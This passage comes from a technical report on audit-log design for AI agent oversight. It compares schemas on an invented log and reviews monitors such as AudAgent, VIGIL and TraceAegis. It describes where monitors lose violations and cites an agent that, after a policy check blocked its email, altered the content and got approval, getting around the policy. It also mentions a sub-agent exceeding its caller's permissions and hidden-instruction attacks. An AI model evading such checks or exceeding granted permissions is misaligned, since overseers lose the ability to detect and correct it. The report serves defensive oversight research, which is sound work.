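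If both attached the same contract, the company's agents broke the rule. The overseer can't tell, because the log shows only the number of attachments. The digests don't help, since each also covers the recipient and would differ even if the files were identical. If the log included the file hashes, the two rows would share a value and the overseer could easily find the breach.

Technically, this log can pass the same-record test for this rule, because emails with different recipients or attachment hashes almost certainly produce different digests. But the test assumes an auditor who can extract everything a record implies, and in practice nobody can work backwards from a digest to an unknown file. A digest is informative only to someone who already has the original or can guess it.

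Oswal reduces the file hashes to a count because no rule in the system's reference set depends on which files an email contains. That set covers 19 fields across five types of action: 11 policy fields, six derived fields and two payload fields. The set is Oswal's own, so it may not resemble other companies' rules. A field that seems unnecessary for every rule about a single email can also be the only link between two emails.

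A company can reclassify the field later without invalidating old entries, because the digest doesn't depend on the tiers. But only new entries would include the file hashes, so a breach that began before the change and finished after it would go undetected. Reclassifying also carries a privacy risk. If an administrator moved the subject line into the policy tier, subject lines would immediately start leaving the agent's software, and no blocked action would alert anyone. Oswal's system lets customers set a limit that administrators can't override, but the limit is off by default.

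### Hashed and pseudonymous identifiers

Hashing a field can protect it without withholding it completely. Software can still check whether two hashes are equal, which is often enough for a join key, so Oswal's objection that hashing everything would leave rules with nothing to match on is too strong. But software can't tell from a hashed address whether the recipient is outside the company, so the log would need the domain as a separate field.

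| What the log stores | Can overseers match records across departments? | Who can identify the person or file? |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | Yes, if the formats agree | Anyone who reads the log |
| Plain hash | Yes, if the formats agree | Anyone who can guess the value |
| Hash with a secret key | Only if departments share the key | Anyone with the key who can guess the value |
| Random pseudonym | Only if departments share the lookup table | Anyone with the table |
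| Domain or count | No | Usually nobody, from that field alone |

Plain hashes protect email addresses poorly. Someone with a list of a customer's staff can hash every address and look for matches. Oswal's digest has a similar weakness if a reader knows everything except the six-digit patient number, because a laptop can try all one million possible numbers in seconds. Long documents are harder to guess from their hashes, but anyone with a copy of a document can check whether an agent sent it.

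A secret key prevents this kind of guessing by outsiders. The company could give the key to a small team that computes the hashes for every department, so overseers could match records without seeing names. Changing the key every month would limit how much anyone could learn about one person, but overseers couldn't link the records of a violation that continued into the next month. Replacing pseudonyms causes the same problem. Like Clio's minimum group size, these measures can hide a small group of attackers along with everyone else.

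Neither method exempts the log from data protection law. The GDPR still treats pseudonymous records as personal data for a company that can link them back to people.

### Checking a privacy policy while the agent runs

Another option is to check the data before the log discards it. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, present a tool that compares an agent's behaviour with a written privacy policy as the agent works:

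1. Several language models read the policy, and software combines their answers by majority vote. For each type of data, the result lists when the company may collect it, why it may process it, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it.
2. A program on the user's device labels the types of data that enter and leave the agent. It builds on Presidio, a tool for detecting personal data.
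3. A graph links specific terms to general ones, so that a rule about location information also covers an IP address.
4. Automata check the labelled events. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them.

Suppose the policy allows a shopping assistant to collect a user's address and share it only with a courier. A simplified automaton for this rule might be:

```
not collected --user gives address--> collected
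collected     --sent to courier-----> shared as permitted
collected     --sent to anyone else-> violation
```

The automaton only has to remember the current state, so the tool can check each event immediately instead of rereading the whole log.

Zheng and colleagues report that AudAgent detected potential violations in real time in agents built with common frameworks. They also found that many privacy policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers. Many agents, including ones that used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process these numbers through outside tools. An agent can therefore follow its policy and still mishandle the numbers, so AudAgent blocks this processing even when the policy would allow it.

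All of this depends on labelling data with the correct type. If the program fails to recognise an address because the user wrote "the blue house opposite the station", the automaton receives no event and reports no violation. If the program mistakes a nine-digit order number for a Social Security number, it may block a harmless order. Majority voting helps with reading the policy, but it can't correct mislabelled data.

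The formal definition of compliance also applies to one task at a time. A policy might allow an agent to share a user's postcode in one task and date of birth in another, but forbid giving both to the same company. Each task would pass when checked alone, so finding the breach would require a record that links the user and the recipient across tasks.

A company could combine this approach with field tiers. Before discarding the subject line of Oswal's email, software could label it as health data and log only the label. Without reading about any patient, an overseer could then check for violations of a rule against emailing health data to outsiders. But if the label were wrong, nothing in the log could be used to correct it.

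## The same agent log under three schemas

After a company decides which details its logs may keep, it still has to decide how to arrange them. The invented log below shows how much each choice affects which violations overseers can detect. The purchasing department runs the agents `buyer-2` and `shipping-1`, and the sales department runs `sales-4`. Accounts `a-21` and `a-35` belong to two employees who give the agents work.

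### Ten events

| Event | Time | Department | Agent | Session | Account | Action | Data class | Destination | Authority | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 09:02 | Purchasing | `buyer-2` | s-1 | a-21 | Export customer list, blocked | Restricted | Outside drive | None | 0 |
| e2 | 09:10 | Purchasing | `buyer-2` | s-2 | a-35 | Order desks | Ordinary | Norden Office | `order` | 1,800 |
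| e3 | 09:12 | Purchasing | `buyer-2` | s-2 | a-35 | Delegate delivery to `shipping-1` | Ordinary | Internal | `buyer-2` holds `order`, `courier`, `files` | 0 |
| e4 | 09:13 | Purchasing | `shipping-1` | s-3, started by e3 | a-35 | Read staff database | Restricted | Internal | `staff` | 0 |
| e5 | 09:15 | Purchasing | `shipping-1` | s-3, started by e3 | a-35 | Write shared file `delivery.txt` | Ordinary | Internal | `files` | 0 |
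| e6 | 09:16 | Purchasing | `shipping-1` | s-3, started by e3 | a-35 | Book courier | Ordinary | Courier firm | `courier` | 90 |
| e7 | 10:40 | Sales | `sales-4` | s-4 | a-21 | Export customer list, blocked | Restricted | Outside drive | None | 0 |
| e8 | 11:05 | Sales | `sales-4` | s-4 | a-21 | Read `delivery.txt` | Ordinary | Internal | `files` | 0 |
| e9 | 11:20 | Sales | `sales-4` | s-4 | a-21 | Grant for an email with text `5c1e` | Ordinary | `fit@example.net` | `ap-6`, approved by `j.berg` | 0 |
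| e10 | 11:21 | Sales | `sales-4` | s-4 | a-21 | Send certified email with text `5c1e` | Ordinary | `fit@example.net` | `ap-6` | 3 |

The authorization server writes e9, and the agents' software writes the rest. The code `5c1e` is a hash of the email's text.

The tree files events by department, agent, session and step. A session that another agent started goes below the step that started it:

```
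purchasing
└─ buyer-2
   ├─ s-1: e1
   └─ s-2: e2, e3
            └─ shipping-1, s-3: e4, e5, e6
sales
└─ sales-4
   └─ s-4: e7, e8, e9, e10
```

The faceted version indexes every event by actor, account, action, data class, destination, authority and time. Each record still contains the other details, such as the price and the caller, but software has to open the record to read them.

In the tagged version, each writer records every detail under names of its own. The two blocked exports might begin like this:

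```
e1   account: a-21   action: export       blocked: yes
e7   user: 21        task: export-list    status: denied
```

### Five questions

"Direct" means that the layout already groups or indexes the records needed for the answer. "Full scan" means that the answer is in the log, but software has to open records one by one to find it. "Labels" means that a search works only if the writers used the same names or somebody has matched the different names.

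| Question | Tree | Facets | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the email authorized? | Direct | Direct | Labels |
| Did one account try a blocked action through several agents? | Full scan | Direct | Labels |
| Did a sub-agent exceed its caller's permission? | Direct | Full scan | Labels |
| How much did each department's agents spend? | Direct | Full scan | Labels |
| Did restricted data reach the email? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
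| The same question, with provenance links | Direct | Direct | Labels |

The email was authorized, because `j.berg` approved that text for that recipient a minute before `sales-4` sent it. In the tree, the grant and the email are next to each other in s-4. In the faceted log, a search for `ap-6` under authority returns both. With tags, the server might write `grant: ap-6` and the agent might write `approval: ap-6`, so a search on either key would find only one of the two entries.

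Account a-21 tried the same blocked export through two agents. An overseer can see this in the faceted log by filtering for blocked exports and grouping them by account. The tree has no level for accounts, so software must open every session in both departments to find the related attempts. To find them in the tagged log, someone has to know that `blocked: yes` and `status: denied` mean the same thing, and that user 21 is a-21.

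An auditor can answer this question from any of the three versions only because the log includes refused actions. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then changes the content and gets a person's approval. If the log omits the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the policy.

The sub-agent `shipping-1` read the staff database, which its caller, `buyer-2`, does not have permission to do. In the tree, that read is below e3, which lists `buyer-2`'s permissions. The caller is not one of the seven facets, so software checking the faceted log has to open `shipping-1`'s records to see who started each session. The tag search works here only because purchasing runs both agents and uses the same key for the caller in each.

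Overseers can settle this question only if the log records the caller's permissions at the time. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) cautions that a tool registry shows that a tool exists, but not that a particular caller could use it in that run.

Purchasing's agents spent 1,890 euros and the sales agent spent 3 euros. The tree can keep a subtotal for each department's branch, but the faceted log has no index for prices. With tags, purchasing might call the price `eur` and sales might call it `fee`. The tree's subtotal for purchasing is correct only because `shipping-1` belongs to that department. If it belonged to a logistics department, its 90 euros would still be counted under purchasing, because the tree places `shipping-1` below the step that called it.

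### Adding provenance links

Without provenance links, nobody can tell from any version of the log whether restricted data reached the email. The log could contain the same ten records whether `shipping-1` copied home addresses from the staff database into `delivery.txt` or wrote only "leave at reception" in the file.

Shared names do not prove that data from the database reached the email, even though one session read the database and wrote the file, and another read the file and sent the email. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) calls this kind of mistaken inference the connection trap. If a supplier sells bolts and a project uses bolts, the project may still have bought them from someone else.

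Three links settle the question:

```
e5   derived from e4
e8   derived from e5
e10  derived from e8
```

In the tree and the faceted log, an overseer can follow the identifiers back from the email to e4, whose data class is "restricted". With tags, purchasing might call the link `derived_from` while sales calls it `source`, and the overseer could then fail to follow the links from one department to the other. The links don't change the other four answers. They must record what actually went into each text, because if software links everything an agent has read, they show only a possible leak, as taint labels do.

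### Layout and information content

The tree and the faceted log differ in how much work three of the questions take, but they decide exactly the same ones. This follows from the same-record test. Let *h(x)* be the tree that run *x* leaves, and let *g* be the conversion from the tree to the faceted log:

```
if h(x) = h(y), then g(h(x)) = g(h(y))     always true
if g(h(x)) = g(h(y)), then h(x) = h(y)     true only if g loses nothing
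```

If both lines hold, any two runs that look the same in one layout also look the same in the other, so overseers can decide the same policies from either layout. The layouts can still differ in the resources they need and in what overseers see by default. If only the first line holds, overseers can decide no more policies from the faceted log than from the tree, and possibly fewer.

Miller, Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan (1993) generalize this idea for databases in *The Use of Information Capacity in Schema Integration and Translation*. One schema dominates another if software can convert any data stored under the second into the first and then recover the original. For example, an employee table with an age column dominates the same table without one. Two schemas are equivalent if the conversion pairs up all their possible contents one to one.

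Miller and colleagues define equivalence to allow any pairing, even an arbitrary list, so they warn that it is most useful when the pairing reflects what the data mean. For an audit, the conversion that matters is the one the company's software actually performs. They also show that a view that loses information can still be used to answer queries about the data it contains. An overseer's dashboard can therefore leave details out, provided the company keeps the full log behind it.

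Converting a tree can lose the information held in each event's position. If someone exports the log to a spreadsheet with one row per event and no column for the caller, the spreadsheet won't show that `buyer-2` started s-3. In Codd's procedure, the designer avoids this loss by copying the identifier of each level into every record below it before removing that level.

Dropping a single detail can make a question undecidable in every layout:

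| Detail removed | Question that becomes undecidable | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Text hash in e9 | Was the email authorized? | `j.berg` approved a different text |
| Accounts in e1 and e7 | Did one account make both attempts? | Two employees tried once each |
| Caller of s-3 | Did a sub-agent exceed its caller's permission? | An employee started the session directly |
| Link from e5 to e4 | Did restricted data reach the email? | The file held only delivery instructions |
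| Price in e6 | How much did purchasing's agents spend? | The courier charged some other amount |

The seven facets do not include the text hash, the caller, the links or the price. If the company kept only the facets, it could answer just one of the five questions, the one about the blocked export.

*VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents' behaviour, measured the effect of this kind of loss. One version still observed each tool call but could not match the values in it, such as file paths and targets, to the policy. Its recall of violations fell by 31.9 percentage points and its precision by 11.6. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) notes that detection becomes impossible in principle if software deletes suppressed evidence instead of marking it as suppressed.

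Layout can still affect how many violations overseers find, because people have limited time and detection software is imperfect. An overseer who opens only the sales branch sees one refused export and one approved email, neither alarming. *TraceAegis* (2025) presents a detector that divides agents' traces into a hierarchy of small units of work and derives rules for each. Without the hierarchy, the rules became tangled and detection dropped substantially. Similarly, in Azarafrooz's test of linking sessions, a model did better with selected messages than with the full log.

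### What each layout costs

| Cost | Tree | Facets | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design work | Choosing one order of levels | Agreeing on the dimensions and their values | Almost none at first |
| Labelling errors | An event in the wrong branch | A wrong value in one facet | Synonyms and missing tags |
| Storage | Branch names stored once | An index for each facet | Names repeated in each record |
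| Query time | Short within a branch, long across branches | Short for any facet | Short for a known name |
| Schema changes | Refiling, and rewriting saved queries | A new field, "unknown" in old events | Immediate, but old events lack the tag |
| Privacy exposure | Easy to limit a reader to one branch | One search can reveal all of a person's activity | Personal data can be under any name |

The difference in query time between layouts grows with the size of the log. If 40 of a log's million events come from account a-21, an index of accounts lets software open 40 records instead of a million. Keeping seven such indexes is practical, unlike keeping a full data cube. Codd points out that an index adds no information to the data. A company can therefore add or remove one without changing which policies it can check.

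Changing a tree is harder, because queries depend on its shape. Codd arranged the same data on parts and projects in five different trees. A program written for any one of those trees to list a project's parts failed on at least three of the other four. Some of these failures happened because the program looked for a file that did not exist, and others because it never opened a file that held data it needed. An audit query that never opened a needed file could miss violations without producing an error.

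The index that exposes a-21's two attempts also reduces the employee's privacy, because anyone with access can see everything else that employee asked agents to do. A company could let most readers search by agent and destination, and reserve searches by account for a small team. Such limits are harder to set with tags, because an employee's name might be under `user`, `requester` or `note`.

### The best case for each

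A tree works best when overseers mostly ask who started a piece of work and what followed from it. Software can build the tree as the agents run, without anyone first agreeing on a vocabulary, and each manager can have access to one branch. The evidence from *TraceAegis* also favours a tree, but it concerns an automated detector, and people reading a log may not benefit as much.

The case for facets is that cross-boundary violations usually involve a combination of conditions that no single tree puts first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that every audit record should follow one schema, so that overseers can query and compare records across the whole system. It also proposes that each component that enforces a decision add its result to that decision's record, so that an overseer would find the approval and the outcome in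 one place.

Tags are most useful when agents do things the designers did not expect. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that agents can divide the same job in different ways, each requiring different evidence. A tag can record evidence that a fixed list of fields leaves out, and the company can make the tag a facet if it proves useful.

A company can use all three schemas by storing each event once, with all its fields and links, and letting overseers browse the records as a tree or search them by facet or tag.

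### A design procedure

The order of the following steps matters because a company that starts with the log's layout may find out too late that a policy needs a field it lacks.

1. Write the policies. Bishop, Wee and Frank, in *Goal-Oriented Auditing and Logging*, express each rule as an action and a condition that must hold if the action occurs. For the email, the rule would be "if an agent emails an outside address, then a person has already approved that text for that recipient".

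2. List the fields and links that each policy needs. Bishop and colleagues did this for the Network File System, which lets one computer use files stored on another. Its server issues "file handles", which work like tickets, so an attacker who guesses one can open the file. To detect this, the log must record who received each handle and who later presented it.

The list has to allow for questions that will only come up later. *Correct Audit Logging* (Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, 2016) gives the example of a hospital that lets staff override access controls in an emergency. If a patient's information leaks, the hospital will want to know who read that patient's files. It can't predict which patient that will be, so it must log every file that staff read after an override. The paper proposes that software add the logging code from a written specification, because developers who add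 it by hand can miss relevant events.

3. Choose the join keys. In the ten events, these are the account, the grant number, the file name and the event identifiers. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes what happens without a shared identifier for each decision, as evidence ends up scattered across agents' own logs, tool logs and messages. Every department has to use the same keys from the start, because software may be unable to add them to old records.

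4. Choose the groupings. Some should match the questions that overseers ask every day, such as spending by department. Others should cut across the company's structure, such as blocked actions by account, because no department would think to look at those.

5. Plant known violations and test. Someone who did not design the log should stage violations of each policy, spread over several agents and sessions, along with harmless work that looks similar. Zhao and colleagues suggest then deleting fields or whole records and repeating the checks. An auditor who answers "undecidable" when the evidence is gone should get full marks. They would also count false accusations and time each check, but they have not run such a test.

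The last step can catch mistakes that remain after careful design. Bishop and colleagues derived six logging requirements and argued on paper that the resulting log would expose six known attacks. One of the attacks is visible only if the log records the file name in each lookup request. Their text includes that requirement, but their summary table lists a different one instead. An engineer who worked from the table would build a log that doesn't show the attack, and planting the attack would reveal the error.

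Even if the checks catch all 20 violations planted in a small test, the true miss rate for violations of that kind could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

### The closest published test

No published test appears to compare a tree, facets and tags on the same agent log. The nearest one, in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), varies what agents record. The paper proposes that companies deposit money, which a user receives if the records show that an agent broke a promise. A program must be able to check each promise, so the paper tests how many violations such checks detect in ordinary records and in more structured ones. One change was to record a customer's permission as a separate object instead of leaving it in the conversation.

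| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected, original records | Detected, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks through hidden instructions) | 427 | 399 | Not tested |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 49 | 164 |
| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Hua and colleagues report that overall detection rose from 63.6% to 79.8% with more structured records. They tried these records on only two of the three benchmarks, so the second figure includes the original result for AgentDojo. The whole gain comes from τ³-bench, where detection rose from 18% to 60%. False alarms rose only from 20 to 22 in 298 runs without a violation. Some occurred because a detail was still only in the conversation. In one, a user gave an agent his wife's email address and asked it to send her the hotel details, and the check flagged the email because her address was not on the structured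 list of recipients.

Language models labelled the violations in τ³-bench and ClawsBench by majority vote. Their labels matched human labels in 27 of 30 sampled τ³-bench runs and 24 of 30 sampled ClawsBench runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but label errors alone probably couldn't explain a threefold rise. Recording and committing the records took under 80 milliseconds per tool call, even with signatures, and cost less than a cent per session.

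These results support putting more policy-relevant details into structured fields. They do not show whether overseers would find more violations with a tree or with facets. To test that, researchers could give different groups of overseers the same fields, links and planted violations in different layouts, then compare how many violations each group found and how long it took.
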